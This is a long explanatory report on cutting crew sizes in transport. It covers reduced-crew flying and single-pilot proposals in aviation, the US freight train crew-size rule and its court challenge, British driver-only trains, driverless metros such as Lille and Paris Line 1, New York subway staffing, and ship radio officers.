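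For eMCO to be as safe as having two pilots in the cockpit, something must detect a pilot's incapacitation about as fast as a colleague would. In an old simulator study, colleagues took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice subtle incapacitation, with an average of 90 seconds. Cameras can track eyelids, but glasses and changing light may defeat them, and pilots are unlikely to accept wearing medical sensors. Some Boeing aircraft already display an alert when nobody has touched certain controls for a while, but a healthy pilot may have no reason to touch them during a quiet cruise.

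Trains use a "dead man's switch" that the driver must keep operating, but an incapacitated driver's foot can hold a pedal down, as happened in a 2003 accident at Waterfall in Australia. A flight attendant could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but if pilots fall ill at random moments, the next check would come seven and a half minutes later on average, five times the delay with a second pilot in the next seat. Cargo flights usually have no flight attendants.

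Simons (2025), an aeromedical specialist who also worked on the EASA study, argues that it could be catastrophic if the lone pilot suddenly lost consciousness, because he or she might be unable to wake the other pilot in time. ALPA's *Aeromedical concerns with extended minimum crew operations* (2025) makes the same argument. The pilots' union has jobs at stake, but the problem it describes is real. If an aircraft loses cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a pilot has about 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, and the sleeping pilot would have to wake up and put on a mask in that time.

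Even a healthy pilot may need the toilet during a 150-minute shift alone at the controls. Zon and Roelen note that the lone pilot must stay strapped in, while healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between toilet breaks on average. A pilot who can't wait has to hand the controls to someone who may have just woken up.

### Germanwings and the empty seat

A pilot alone in the cockpit can also crash the aircraft deliberately. On March 24, 2015, the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525 left the cockpit, and the co-pilot locked him out and flew the Airbus A320 into the French Alps. All 150 people aboard died. Three days later, EASA recommended that airlines keep at least two people in the cockpit at all times, including at least one qualified pilot. When a pilot went to the toilet, a flight attendant would come in, as was already normal at American airlines. The attendant couldn't fly the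 aircraft but could raise the alarm and open the door.

In July 2016, EASA changed its advice to let each airline decide, after assessing its own risks, whether to keep two people in the cockpit at all times. Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, and other German airlines dropped the practice in 2017. They argued that it had not made flying safer and had created new risks, because swapping people in and out kept the cockpit door open longer, at moments an attacker could predict, and gave more people access to the cockpit. Pilots deliberately crash airliners too rarely for anyone to test this argument against accident rates.

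Under the relaxed advice, a pilot may be alone for a few minutes. Allowing two and a half hours would be a much larger step. EASA lists protection against security threats among the features a future cockpit would need before the agency considers smaller crews. A hijacker or violent passenger could also stop the resting pilot from returning to the flight deck.

### One pilot for the whole flight

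Removing the second pilot altogether is harder, especially near the ground, where even a short delay in taking over could be fatal. A replacement system would have to detect the pilot's collapse almost instantly, then complete or abandon the take-off, choose an airport and land. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck conclude that such an aircraft must in practice be able to fly itself.

Some small aircraft already have a system, sold by the electronics company Garmin, that diverts to an airport and lands if the pilot stops responding. But once an airliner can fly itself in every foreseeable situation, its pilot mostly watches, perhaps for hours, and must then make a difficult decision at short notice when something unforeseen happens. Researchers know little about how well a bored person makes such decisions.

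Another proposal is to put the second pilot on the ground. If each ground pilot works with one aircraft throughout its flight, the airline saves no labour and becomes dependent on a communications link that can fail or be attacked. The airline saves labour only if one ground pilot watches several flights, and two of those flights might need help at the same moment. Training a flight attendant as a backup would avoid the need for that link, but every flight would have to carry someone with that training who had kept in practice.

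Roelen and van Droogenbroeck reject the simplest option, letting one pilot fly today's airliners under rules like those for small jets. Regulators accept a lower level of safety for small aircraft, so a good record of single-pilot flying in them would not show that it was safe enough for an airline.

### Who has to prove it

Zon and Roelen concluded that an equivalent level of safety for eMCO "can currently not be demonstrated". They had found no adequate replacement for a colleague who spots incapacitation and checks the other pilot's work, and no reliable way to manage sleep inertia. This does not show that eMCO would cause more accidents. The conclusion was based partly on a lack of information, because manufacturers had told the researchers that new aircraft would monitor the pilot but had not explained how. In December 2022, for instance, Airbus had presented aims that included simpler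 controls, help with failures and a safe way to take a toilet break, but had not detailed how it would achieve them.

The evidence on eMCO comes from 14 crews across two simulators and is even sparser than the accident data the 1981 task force had. This time, however, those who want a smaller crew must show that it is equivalent to the existing one, so the second pilot stays as long as the evidence is uncertain.

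Pilots' unions have opposed single-pilot airliners. In 2018, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) campaigned against a proposal in Congress for research into single-pilot cargo aircraft, and Congress dropped it. In 2023, ALPA joined the European Cockpit Association and the international pilots' federation in a campaign to keep at least two pilots on airliners.

The dispute also limited what EASA's researchers could say in public. Ferraiuolo (2025), in *Final report on stakeholder engagement*, records that they consulted Airbus, Dassault, Embraer, airlines, regulators and pilots' groups. But in September 2023 EASA asked them to stop updating and promoting their website, and they dropped plans for a LinkedIn account because the subject was sensitive. EASA also decided that they should not attend public conferences. The technical reports are still public, including the results that don't favour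 either side.

EASA has since turned to improving cockpits that still have two pilots. Its 2025 safety plan prioritizes a "smart cockpit" that reduces workload and monitors the crew's alertness. The agency would consider new ways of operating only after this equipment has proved its benefit in ordinary two-pilot flying. This delays any reduction in crew, but it could also produce the evidence for one, because manufacturers could show how often the equipment caught problems that a second pilot missed, and how often it failed. The EU is still paying for related research. One project listed in its CORDIS database, RESPONSE, covers both help for reduced crews and systems to take over from an incapacitated single pilot.

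### The Citation exemption

American policy has moved back towards two pilots for some smaller jets. In September 2026, the FAA rescinded a decades-old exemption that had allowed one pilot to fly certain Cessna Citations. The decision reportedly affected about 1,250 aircraft.

These aircraft were in a weaker legal position than the Citation 525, even though one pilot could fly either. The 525 is certified for a single pilot, based on tests of its particular cockpit and equipment, and under the European certificate its owner can't make significant changes to either without permission. The older arrangement depended on the FAA continuing to exempt owners from a two-pilot requirement that stayed in force. When the exemption ended, the requirement applied again without a new rule.

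An owner who has been flying alone under the exemption now needs a second pilot, which is a large recurring cost for a small aircraft. Comparing how often these models crashed per flight hour with one pilot and with two would help show whether the change makes passengers safer. But owners flying alone and professional crews probably also differ in training and recent experience, so a difference in crash rates might not be due only to the number of pilots.

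## Freight train crews: from five people to two, and the fight over one

American freight railroads had no federal minimum crew size until 2024. For most of the twentieth century, state laws and union contracts set crew sizes, and the railroads had to get rid of them one at a time.

### Full-crew laws and the firemen

Many states passed "full-crew" laws around the start of the twentieth century. A 1907 Arkansas law required freight trains of 25 or more cars on longer lines to carry an engineer, a fireman, a conductor and three brakemen. Brakemen had once climbed along the cars to set each brake by hand. By 1907 many trains had air brakes that the engineer controlled from the locomotive, but the law applied to those trains too. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1911. In 1968 the railroads argued that technology had made the extra men useless, and the Court replied that the legislature should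 weigh their cost against safety. The railroads had done better with voters, who repealed California's law in 1964 and Washington's in 1966.

The fireman was an easier target because his job was to feed the fire and tend the boiler of a steam locomotive, and diesels have no fire. A 1937 agreement had kept firemen on most diesels anyway. Their union said that they kept a lookout and could take over from a sick engineer, much as pilots later defended keeping a third crew member in the cockpit. In 1963, with a national strike looming, Congress sent the dispute to binding arbitration. The arbitrators let railroads abolish up to 90% of firemen's posts on diesels in freight and yard service. They protected firemen with long service, so many posts disappeared only when someone retired or moved to another job. The two sides didn't reach a lasting settlement until 1972.

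A typical crew in the 1960s had an engineer, a fireman, a conductor and two brakemen. The average fell from about five people then to two in the 1990s, according to the federal appeals court decision in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (11th Cir. 2026). New technology made the smaller crews possible. In the 1980s, for example, railroads replaced the caboose crew with a device on the last car that reports brake pressure by radio. But railroads mostly had to bargain for smaller crews, often by sharing the savings with the workers who stayed.

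### What the two remaining people do

The engineer drives the train. The conductor is in charge of the crew, keeps track of the cars and their cargo, talks to dispatchers, and deals with mechanical trouble, which can mean walking back along a train nearly three miles long.

Two technologies do part of the conductor's work. One of them, positive train control, can stop a train before it hits another train, takes a curve too fast, enters a work zone without permission or runs through a switch set the wrong way. A conductor might otherwise catch these errors. But the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railroad safety, identified eight safety functions that conductors perform and the system doesn't. The system also sometimes fails or goes out of service.

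An alerter guards against an incapacitated engineer by sounding alarms and then stopping the train if the engineer doesn't touch the controls for a certain time. Replacing a conductor in this role is much easier than replacing a second pilot, because an aircraft has to land and a train only has to stop. But an alerter only partly replaces a conductor, since someone may still have to set hand brakes on the stopped train, help the engineer, or separate the cars to let an ambulance through a blocked crossing.

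### Lac-Mégantic

Late on July 5, 2013, an engineer working alone parked a Montreal, Maine & Atlantic Railway (MMA) train on a slope at Nantes, Quebec. It had five locomotives and 72 tank cars carrying about 7.7 million litres of crude oil. He set seven hand brakes and tested them, but he left the locomotives' air brakes on, so the test couldn't show whether the hand brakes alone would hold the train.

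The lead locomotive was smoking heavily. The engineer and a traffic controller in Maine agreed by radio to leave it running until morning. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* records that the engineer's taxi driver noticed oil landing on the windshield and asked whether the locomotive should be left like that. At 11:40 p.m. someone reported a fire on the train. Firefighters put it out by shutting down the engine, as the railroad had instructed. They and the track foreman MMA had sent to meet them then left.

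With no engine running, air slowly leaked out of the brakes. At about 1 a.m. the train began to roll toward the town of Lac-Mégantic, 7.2 miles away. It reached 65 miles per hour and derailed near the town centre, spilling about 6 million litres of oil, which caught fire and exploded. Forty-seven people died, about 2,000 had to leave their homes, and 40 buildings were destroyed.

No Canadian rule had prevented MMA from using one-person crews. Another railway, the Quebec North Shore and Labrador, tried them in 1996 and had a collision on the second day. Investigators found that one-person operation contributed to the collision. The railway resumed one-person operation in 1997 under 69 conditions, including at least 120 hours of training for engineers and equipment to warn them of nearby trains. MMA considered those conditions unattainable. In 2008 the industry rewrote its operating rules with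 the approval of the regulator, Transport Canada, and railways no longer needed exemptions to run one-person trains.

Transport Canada's Quebec office repeatedly expressed concern about MMA's plans. But in February 2012 the department told the company that it did not issue approvals for one-person operations, and that MMA only had to comply with the existing rules. MMA had planned about four hours of training for each engineer, but several, including the one who parked the train at Nantes, instead got a short briefing in a manager's office. Transport Canada had begun research in 2009 on how to assess plans for one-person operations, and issued internal guidance to its staff in March 2013, four months before the disaster.

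### Would a conductor have prevented it?

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Investigation findings in the July 2013 rail accident in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec* (2014) lists 18 causes and contributing factors, and the one-person crew is not among them. The Board could not determine whether having only one operator contributed to the train being poorly secured or to the decision to leave the smoking locomotive running. It did find that MMA failed to manage the risks of major operational changes and that Transport Canada did not adequately oversee those changes.

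The evidence on the hand brakes is mixed. The Board's tests showed that one person could set enough of them in a reasonable time, but its survey found that two-person crews met MMA's minimum more consistently than engineers working alone. The minimum for this train was nine, which would not have held it either.

By the Board's figures, the train started rolling when its total braking force dropped to about 146,000 pounds, of which the air brakes still supplied about 97,400. The seven hand brakes therefore supplied only about 48,600 pounds, a third of what the train needed. At the same average force per brake, it would have taken about 21 hand brakes to hold the train without the air brakes, though hand brakes vary a lot. A conductor who insisted only on the company's minimum number of hand brakes would not have prevented the disaster, but one who insisted on a proper brake test or objected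 to leaving the locomotive running might have. The taxi driver did question leaving it running, but the engineer had less reason to listen to him than to a colleague.

Canada restored the second person within weeks. On July 23, 2013, it ordered railways to use at least two qualified people on any train with loaded tank cars of dangerous goods, and not to leave such a train unattended on a main track. The directive from Transport Canada (2013) also gave railways five days to secure unattended locomotive cabs against intruders. In December officials approved new rules to replace the temporary order, according to Fire Fighting in Canada, and MMA gave up one-person crews altogether.

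The crew requirement was the part of the order least connected to the accident. The first cause on the Board's list was that MMA had left the train unattended on a sloping main track with a faulty locomotive. Yet the Board's review of the later rule changes noted that none of them included the ban on leaving dangerous goods unattended on a main track.

### Casselton

In December 2013, a grain train derailed near Casselton, North Dakota, and a train carrying crude oil ran into it. One train had two crew members and the other had three. The Federal Railroad Administration credited crew members with "heroic actions" that kept the oil fire from getting much worse, and in 2016 it argued that one person could not have done as much.

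By 2019 the agency had changed its mind and said that a one-person crew with a well-planned emergency procedure could have achieved the same result. That is possible if help can reach the train quickly, but a conductor is already on board. Casselton is better evidence than Lac-Mégantic for keeping a conductor, though it supports only the narrower argument that a conductor can limit the damage after an accident. Whether the job is worth its cost depends heavily on how often this happens, which two dramatic accidents in one year can't show.

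### A rule proposed, withdrawn and revived

The FRA asked an advisory committee to study crew size in August 2013, a month after Lac-Mégantic, but its working group could not agree on recommendations. In March 2016 the agency proposed a two-person minimum with exceptions, but admitted it had no reliable statistics on whether one-person crews were more or less safe. It relied on the two accidents and on six research reports about fatigue, teamwork and the mental demands of the work, none of which compared the accident rates of large and small crews.

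In May 2019, under the first Trump administration, the FRA withdrew the proposal. It said that its accident data did not show one-person crews to be less safe, and that a minimum crew size would hold back automation. It also tried to stop states from setting their own minimums. Federal law can override state law on railroad safety, and the agency argued that its decision not to regulate crew size should do the same.

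The Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, threw out the withdrawal in 2021. It held that the FRA had in effect authorized one-person crews nationwide without proposing to do so or answering the safety concerns most commenters had raised. The agency had declined to require two people because it lacked data, and the court also considered this a poor reason to stop states from requiring them.

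The FRA proposed a minimum crew size again in July 2022. It received about 13,500 comments, more than 98.5% of them in favour. The comments show strong support among the people who chose to write in, many of whom had an interest in the outcome, but they don't measure safety. The agency issued the final rule in April 2024, and it took effect on June 10.

### Two ways to run a train with one person

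The 2024 rule requires at least two people on most trains, with two exceptions that apply according to the railroad's size and what it carries. Class I railroads are the largest, Class II are regional, and Class III are the roughly 600 short lines.

| Railroad | One-person operation | What the railroad must do |
|---|---|---|
| Class II or III | In place for at least two years before June 10, 2024, including any hazardous cargo it already carried for that long | Notify the FRA |
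| Class II or III | New, without hazardous materials | Notify the FRA |
| Class II or III | New, with hazardous materials | Get special approval |
| Class I | Any | Get special approval |

A railroad that only has to give notice must still adopt rules for radio communication and responding to accidents, and equip its locomotives with alerters. Before the rule, the FRA required alerters only on locomotives that travel faster than 25 miles per hour.

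For special approval, a railroad must also assess the risks of using one person and show that its plan is "as safe or safer" than a two-person crew. The public gets 60 days to comment, and the FRA normally decides within 120 days of receiving the petition. If the FRA approves, the railroad must report its safety data every year.

The 2022 proposal would have required only that an operation be "consistent with railroad safety". The final standard is clearer, but it requires railroads to match the safety of two-person crews, which the FRA itself had been unable to compare with that of one-person crews. The railroads told the court that the standard was "virtually impossible to satisfy in practice", a claim that is hard to judge without a record of decisions on real petitions. The annual reports could eventually supply some of the missing safety data, but only if the agency approves enough one-person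 operations to learn from.

### How much evidence a regulator needs

Six railroads and two trade associations challenged the rule, and the Eleventh Circuit upheld it 2–1 on August 11, 2026. The judges disagreed mainly about how much evidence the FRA needed and whether it had considered the rule's cost.

The law requires the agency to issue safety rules "as necessary". The railroads read this to mean that the agency must have evidence proving a rule is essential to safety. Judge Robin Rosenbaum, writing for the majority, read it as letting the agency decide when to regulate, as long as its reasons are sensible. She pointed to research on how crews work together, the growing length of trains, and the limited experience with positive train control. She also accepted first-hand accounts as evidence. In one, a former engineer said that a child on the track did not react to the horn and bell, and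 that his conductor saved the child by running onto the front of the locomotive to give a visible warning.

Rosenbaum reasoned that because major rail accidents are rare, waiting for statistical proof would mean waiting for a substantial number of one-person trains to crash. She quoted an earlier decision, under which an agency "need not suffer the flood before building the levee."

Judge Elizabeth Branch replied in her dissent that the FRA had not identified a single accident caused by having one person instead of two. The agency had reviewed largely the same research in 2019 and found it inadequate. Some of its evidence for supposedly new developments was also old. The evidence on longer trains came from a 2019 study of data up to 2017, and the evidence on uncertain technology came from a 2009 report. Rosenbaum answered that the Ninth Circuit had cancelled the 2019 decision, so it was no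 longer a policy the agency had to justify changing. Notice & Comment's *Eleventh Circuit Review—Reviewed* calls this an interesting variation on the usual dispute over whether an agency has explained a change of position.

Branch is more convincing about what the data show. The FRA emphasized that the rate of human-error accidents rose by more than 40% between 2013 and 2022. But both sides agreed that the largest railroads ran all their mainline trains with at least two people, so much of that increase probably happened with a conductor aboard. The increase may justify caution about any change in how railroads operate, but it is weak evidence about how one-person crews compare with two-person crews.

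However, her argument doesn't show that one-person crews are as safe. The FRA cited its lack of data as the reason for not setting a minimum crew size in 2019. It set one in 2024 despite that lack, and the burden of proof shifted to the other side. The majority found only that the agency could reasonably choose to be cautious until it knew more, not that a second person makes trains safer.

### The missing labour costs

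*Railroads Ask 11th Circ. To Void New Train Crew Size Rule* (Chiem, 2024) reported the railroads' claim that the rule would make labour costs surge. The FRA estimated that the rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years, mainly for alerters and paperwork. It included nothing for conductors' wages, reasoning that railroads already using two people would have no new costs and that those wanting to use one could apply for approval.

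The majority accepted this partly because the FRA had estimated the net cost of extra crew members under its 2016 proposal at only $2.01 million over ten years. That would pay for a handful of conductors, so the FRA was assuming that very few trains would otherwise have run with one person. Branch called it absurd to require labour and leave out its cost. At oral argument, the FRA had acknowledged that it expected two-person crews to remain the general rule.

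The rule could cost much more than the FRA estimated. American railroad conductors and yardmasters earn about $3.7 billion a year, by the figures given earlier. If the rule preserved 1% of that payroll, it would cost $37 million a year. Over ten years, that would be more than 50 times the FRA's estimate for the same period. The cost could still be small if union contracts would have kept the conductors on board anyway. But the railroads fought the rule for years, which suggests that they expected to save more than a few million dollars.

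### What the ruling leaves open

The Biden administration filed its main defence of the rule in September 2024 (Chiem, 2024, *Feds Rip Railroads' 11th Circ. Bid To Void Train Crew Size Rule*). The first Trump administration had withdrawn the earlier proposal, but the second continued Biden's defence of the rule.

Federal crew requirements remain easier to undo than a statute because the FRA could repeal them through a new rulemaking. BLET, the locomotive engineers' union, wants permanent protection for a certified engineer and a certified conductor on each train. The National Taxpayers Union opposes the rule and objects in *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* that Congress has refused to legislate a minimum. In 2023, a train with three people aboard derailed at East Palestine, Ohio. A rail safety bill introduced afterward would have required two people on most freight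 trains, but the full Senate never voted on it.

The unions also gave something up, because the FRA expects its rule to override state crew-size laws, including any that are stricter. Sixteen states nevertheless filed a brief supporting the rule. If a later administration repealed the federal minimum, states could try to enforce their own again, and the dispute over whether the FRA can stop them would probably return to court.

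## Train guards and driverless metros

The second crew member on a passenger train does their most important safety work at the platform. In Britain this person, called the guard or conductor, checks that the doors are clear, closes them, looks along the train again and signals the driver to leave. Guards also put out ramps for wheelchair users and deal with trouble on board. After an accident, they help to stop other trains and lead passengers to safety.

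In driver-only operation, the driver takes over the doors from the guard and decides when it is safe to leave. The driver checks the doors using mirrors or screens on the platform, or screens in the cab fed by cameras on the train, and can radio a signaller to stop other trains. This equipment can't put out a ramp or lead an evacuation, so station staff have to do those jobs or passengers go without.

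A train with a guard can't leave until the guard gives the signal. Once the driver controls the doors, the train can leave with no other staff aboard, even if the company has promised a second person. Much of the British dispute was about this difference.

### From Bedford to Southern

In the early 1980s, British Rail electrified the line from Bedford to London St Pancras and bought trains that a driver could run alone. It planned to start using them in 1982, but the National Union of Railwaymen refused to work them without guards, and the trains stood idle until 1983. Driver-only operation then spread, mostly on commuter lines. By 2019, about a third of the British network had trains whose drivers controlled the doors, according to Railway Technology.

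The largest later dispute began in 2016 at Southern, a commuter railway south of London that belonged to Govia Thameslink Railway (GTR). Southern wanted drivers to control the doors on more routes and guards to become "on-board supervisors". The guards' union, the RMT, began striking in April, and the drivers' union, ASLEF, joined later that year. SHP's *Southern rail* reported the unions' warning that up to 400 guards could lose their jobs. But Southern said in its press release *Independent rail safety body concludes no increased risk from driver only operation* that it would keep a second employee on its trains to help passengers.

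The rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, inspected the new arrangements and published its findings in *GTR* (2017). Its inspector travelled with a driver between Horsham and Bognor Regis by day and night. The camera images varied in quality but were all adequate, and the regulator told GTR to clean the lenses more often. Some stations elsewhere were still too dark, and GTR promised to fix the lighting or have station staff dispatch the trains there.

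The regulator also saw an advantage over guards. Southern had tested keeping the cab screens on until the train reached about 4 mph, so the driver could watch the platform as the train pulled away. A guard could do this only when dispatching from a driving cab. A driver watching the screen might miss a red signal, but GTR's risk assessment concluded that the change could reduce the risk to passengers.

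The regulator found that the plan was legal and could be safe with suitable equipment, procedures and competent staff. The transport secretary told the drivers that this removed any grounds for a strike. According to CIHT's *Rail unions reject train operation review*, ASLEF's leader, Mick Whelan, replied that the regulator had found that driver-only operation can be safe, not that it is. Whelan's reading is closer to what the regulator wrote, though dispatch by a guard also depends on competent staff and good procedures.

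### Platform accidents with and without guards

The best available comparison comes from the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), a safety body owned by the rail industry. It measured harm in "fatalities and weighted injuries", a unit that counts each injury as a fraction of a death. Railway Technology reported that from 2010 to 2015, platform incidents caused 1.35 of these units per billion passenger journeys on trains where conductors operated the doors and 0.87 where drivers did.

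The driver-controlled rate was 36% lower, but that doesn't mean removing guards made platforms safer. Driver-controlled services run mostly on busy commuter routes, where the trains, platforms and passengers differ from those elsewhere. The difference is also small in absolute terms. Britain had roughly 1.7 billion rail journeys a year at the time, and moving all of them from one rate to the other would have changed the total by less than one death or its equivalent a year.

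RSSB was more cautious about its assault data, which showed more harm on trains with conductors. It said it was "not tenable" that having a conductor made assaults more likely, and suggested that regions differ and that passengers may report more assaults when there is a conductor to tell. The platform figures deserve the same caution because they also compare different railways rather than the same railway before and after a change.

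The final check along the train before departure has failed both with and without a guard. At James Street station in Liverpool in 2011, a guard signalled a train to leave while a 16-year-old girl was leaning against it. She fell between the train and the platform and died, and a jury convicted the guard of manslaughter. At Hayes & Harlington in west London in 2015, a driver-only train trapped a woman's hand in its doors and dragged her along the platform. The driver had not noticed her before setting off.

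The case for a guard is stronger once an accident has happened. *The safety-critical role of the guard*, a dossier opposing driver-only trains, describes a train that hit a car. The driver used a red flag to stop a train approaching on the next track, while the conductor discovered leaking fuel and what looked like smoke. They then evacuated the passengers together, and accident investigators commended both. A driver working alone would have had to choose which job to do first. As at Casselton, one accident can't show how often a second crew member matters.

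### A second person, with exceptions

ASLEF settled with Southern in November 2017. Drivers got a 28.5% pay rise over five years, and Southern agreed to have a second safety-trained person on every train the deal covered "except in exceptional circumstances". The RMT, whose members were losing control of the doors, called the deal "shoddy" and continued its campaign.

British rules already allowed for such exceptions. Under the Office of Rail and Road's *Railway Safety Principles on Driver Controlled Operation* (2017), the driver works the doors and determines that it is safe to start, though other staff may be involved. The regulator's *Driver Controlled Operation (DCO)* allows the train to run with only a driver when the rostered second person is unavailable, provided that someone has assessed the route as suitable.

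Between introducing the change in 2017 and spring 2019, Southern reportedly ran 15,000 trains without a second crew member, or about 18 a day. This was a small share of its service, but a wheelchair user who needs a ramp can't easily tell in advance which trains those will be. Southern may have employed nearly as many on-board staff as before, but it no longer guaranteed passengers that one would be on their train.

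The change also took away most of the guards' bargaining power. A guards' strike stops the trains on a railway that can't run without them, but if a line has passed the assessment for driver-only running, the company can keep operating during a supervisors' strike as long as its drivers come to work. Southern's drivers could still stop the service, which helps explain why they got such a large pay rise for accepting more responsibility.

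Some other settlements left guards with a safety role. In 2016 ScotRail agreed that drivers would open the doors on its newly electrified routes but conductors would close them, so a train could not leave without a conductor. Merseyrail, around Liverpool, agreed to keep guards on new trains it had ordered with driver-only operation in mind. In December 2022 train companies included wider driver-only operation in a national pay offer, then dropped the demand after the RMT refused.

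### Four grades of automation

Metros can go further and automate the driving. Engineers classify them by "grade of automation", which depends on the tasks left to staff on the train.

| Grade | Driving | Doors and emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A driver drives, and equipment can brake the train if the driver makes a dangerous mistake | The driver, or a guard |
| 2 | The train drives itself between stations while a driver watches the track | The driver, or a guard |
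| 3 | The train drives itself with nobody at the front | An attendant on board |
| 4 | The train drives itself | Automatic equipment and a control room, with nobody required on board |

London's Victoria line has run at grade 2 since it opened in 1968, and the Docklands Light Railway in east London runs at grade 3. Grade 3 automation removes the driver before the guard because following a signalled route at a controlled speed is easier to automate than helping a sick passenger or getting a crowd out of a tunnel.

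At grade 4, also called unattended operation, no staff member on the train watches the track ahead. This is practical on a metro because its operator, unlike that of a freight train or a driverless car, can keep almost everything else off the track. Tunnels and viaducts have no level crossings, one signalling system controls every train, and doors along the platform edge stop people from falling or climbing down.

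Some human work remains when staff no longer travel on the train. British guidance on unattended trains, the Office of Rail and Road's *Goal-setting Principles*, covers fires, recovering a stranded train, protecting railway workers on the track and keeping intruders out of the control systems. Someone still has to reach a train that stops in a tunnel, and help may take longer to arrive when no staff are aboard.

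### Lille and Paris

Lille, in northern France, opened one of the first fully automated metros in 1983. The city built it with platform doors and short two-car trains that could run about a minute apart. Employing a driver for each of so many small trains would have been expensive. Lille had no metro drivers before the line opened, so automation didn't displace any.

Paris faced a harder task with Line 1, which opened in 1900 and is one of the city's busiest lines. The operator, RATP, converted it to driverless operation between 2007 and 2012 while keeping it open for most of that time. Workers installed the platform doors mostly at night. From November 2011, driverless trains shared the track with trains with drivers, until the last driver left the line in December 2012.

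The project cost about €600 million, including new trains. Wage savings alone could not have justified that. The line had roughly 200 drivers, and if each cost RATP €70,000 a year, recovering the money would have taken more than 40 years. RATP also moved many of the line's existing trains to Line 4, so some of the spending replaced older trains there. It expected other benefits too, including more regular service and the ability to add trains quickly when crowds appeared.

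RATP limited the conflict by negotiating years ahead and promising that no driver would lose a job. Some drivers moved to other lines, where colleagues were retiring, and others trained to supervise Line 1 from its control room. With 16 metro lines, RATP could reassign the drivers from one line fairly easily, but it would be much harder to make the same promise while converting the whole network at once.

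Drivers as a group still lost some of their power to disrupt service by striking. During the pension strikes of December 2019, Line 1 and Line 14, which has been driverless since it opened in 1998, kept running while most of the metro shut down. RATP has since converted Line 4 to driverless operation as well.

In 2018 the international public transport association, UITP, counted 64 fully automated metro lines in 42 cities, with about 1,000 kilometres of track. The total is now considerably higher, as many more lines have opened in China and elsewhere. The NYU Marron Institute's *Research on Subway Operators Influences New York Governor* covers more than 400 transit lines around the world, of which 94% had one operator per train or none and 6% had two.

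### London and New York

London Underground removed its last guards in 2000 but kept its drivers, even on lines where the trains largely drive themselves. Many of its deep tunnels are barely wider than the trains and have no side walkway for evacuation, and some platforms curve too sharply for simple platform doors. In a leaked analysis, Transport for London estimated that going driverless would cost about £7 billion and concluded that it would be poor value. Unions also oppose driverless trains, but the cost of rebuilding the railway has protected drivers at least as much as union opposition has.

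Most New York subway trains still carry both a driver, called an operator, and a conductor, who rides in the middle and works the doors. The conductor's manual requires the doors to stay open for at least ten seconds. The conductor then has to watch from the cab window until the train has moved 75 feet, ready to pull an emergency brake (Khalifeh, 2026, *NYC subway dragging death highlights an old school MTA failsafe*). Because a train is 600 feet long, the conductor is looking for a trapped bag or hand up to 300 feet away in either direction.

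In late September 2026, an A train with a conductor aboard caught a 57-year-old man as he got off in Brooklyn and dragged him to death. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the subway, did not immediately say whether the conductor had followed the rules. The death shows that a conductor's check can fail, though one case can't show whether conductors prevent other deaths. Platform doors would address the danger more directly. After a fatal shoving in 2022, the governor ordered a test of platform doors at three stations, but the MTA never carried it out and instead installed waist-high barriers at some stations.

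The MTA has run some trains with one-person crews since 2005, on shuttles and on the A, G, M and 5 lines, according to Streetsblog Empire State's *Hochul will veto controversial bill mandating two operators on most subway trains*. In 2025 the state legislature voted to require a conductor on any train longer than two cars, which would have ended much of this practice. The bill passed 144–0 in one chamber and 57–2 in the other, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it on December 19, according to Trains' *New York governor vetoes bill requiring two-person subway crews*. In her veto message, Hochul said one-person operation was safe.

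Opponents of the bill relied heavily on the NYU count. *Memo of Opposition* (2026), from a coalition that included the government watchdog Reinvent Albany, restated the count as a claim that 94% of trains in major systems have one operator or none. NYU had counted lines, and busy lines run far more trains than quiet ones, so the share of trains could be different. A count of what other cities do doesn't measure safety, but it does make a large danger unlikely, since so many railways would probably have noticed it.

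The legislature offered weaker evidence when it tried again in 2026. The findings in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S9586A* (2026) cite the September 11 attacks and a later bomb plot as reasons to have conductors on board to respond. They also put the average rush-hour load at more than 10,000 passengers per train, several times what a train can hold. A conductor could help in a tunnel evacuation, but the findings include no estimate of how much.

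The 2026 bill is narrower because it exempts places where one-person operation is already allowed. Both chambers passed it in June, according to PoliticsNY's *Subway staffing* (2026). In early August it was still listed as neither signed nor vetoed.

After the 2025 veto, the head of the Transport Workers Union's New York local said that even without a statute, the union's contract barred the MTA from expanding one-person operation without the union's consent. That contract was up for renewal in 2026, and the local's executive committee rejected a tentative replacement on November 20, reportedly over tougher penalties for absenteeism (The Chief, *Local 100 contract agreement with MTA rejected by union's executive committee*, 2026).

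Estimates of the savings from one-person trains have grown. The MTA put them at $221 million a year in 2022 (Streetsblog NYC, *The Price Is Wrong*, 2022). The Citizens Budget Commission, a fiscal watchdog, later estimated $442 million and now puts them at $500 million. It wants the MTA to start with the L and 7 lines, where trains already drive themselves, which would save $36.5 million a year (Nessen, *MTA should eliminate some jobs to prepare for budget woes, watchdog writes*, 2026).

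The commission would remove the operator from the L and 7 and keep the conductor, which would move both lines towards grade 3. The operator now has few duties besides pressing a button every 20 seconds to show that he or she is alert, while the conductor still works the doors. The 2026 bill might not prevent this change, because it mainly requires each train to carry a conductor, defined as someone other than the driver.

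New York may also get a chance to open a line without drivers, as Lille did. *Automatic For The People?* (Colon, 2026) reported in October that a transit group was urging the MTA to automate the Interborough Express, a planned line between Brooklyn and Queens. The line does not yet have crews whose jobs a union could defend. But the 2026 bill exempts only places where one-person operation is already allowed, so if the bill became law and covered the new line, trains there might need a conductor from the first day.

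## Ship radio officers and minimum crews at sea

A ship in mid-ocean can be days from port. For most of the twentieth century, large ships carried a radio officer, who called for help in Morse code and listened for calls from other ships. An automated distress system replaced radio officers in the 1990s. The rest of the crew has shrunk too, and international rules set no minimum crew size.

### The Titanic and the Californian

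When the Titanic called for help in April 1912, the Californian was only a few miles away, but its only radio operator had already finished for the night. People on board saw the Titanic's rockets but did not realize they were distress signals, according to a history by the U.S. Coast Guard. A more distant ship, the Carpathia, picked up the call and saved about 700 people. More than 1,500 died. *Shipping Emergencies* (1999), a history from the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency that regulates shipping, says the toll might have been lower if the Californian had picked up the message.

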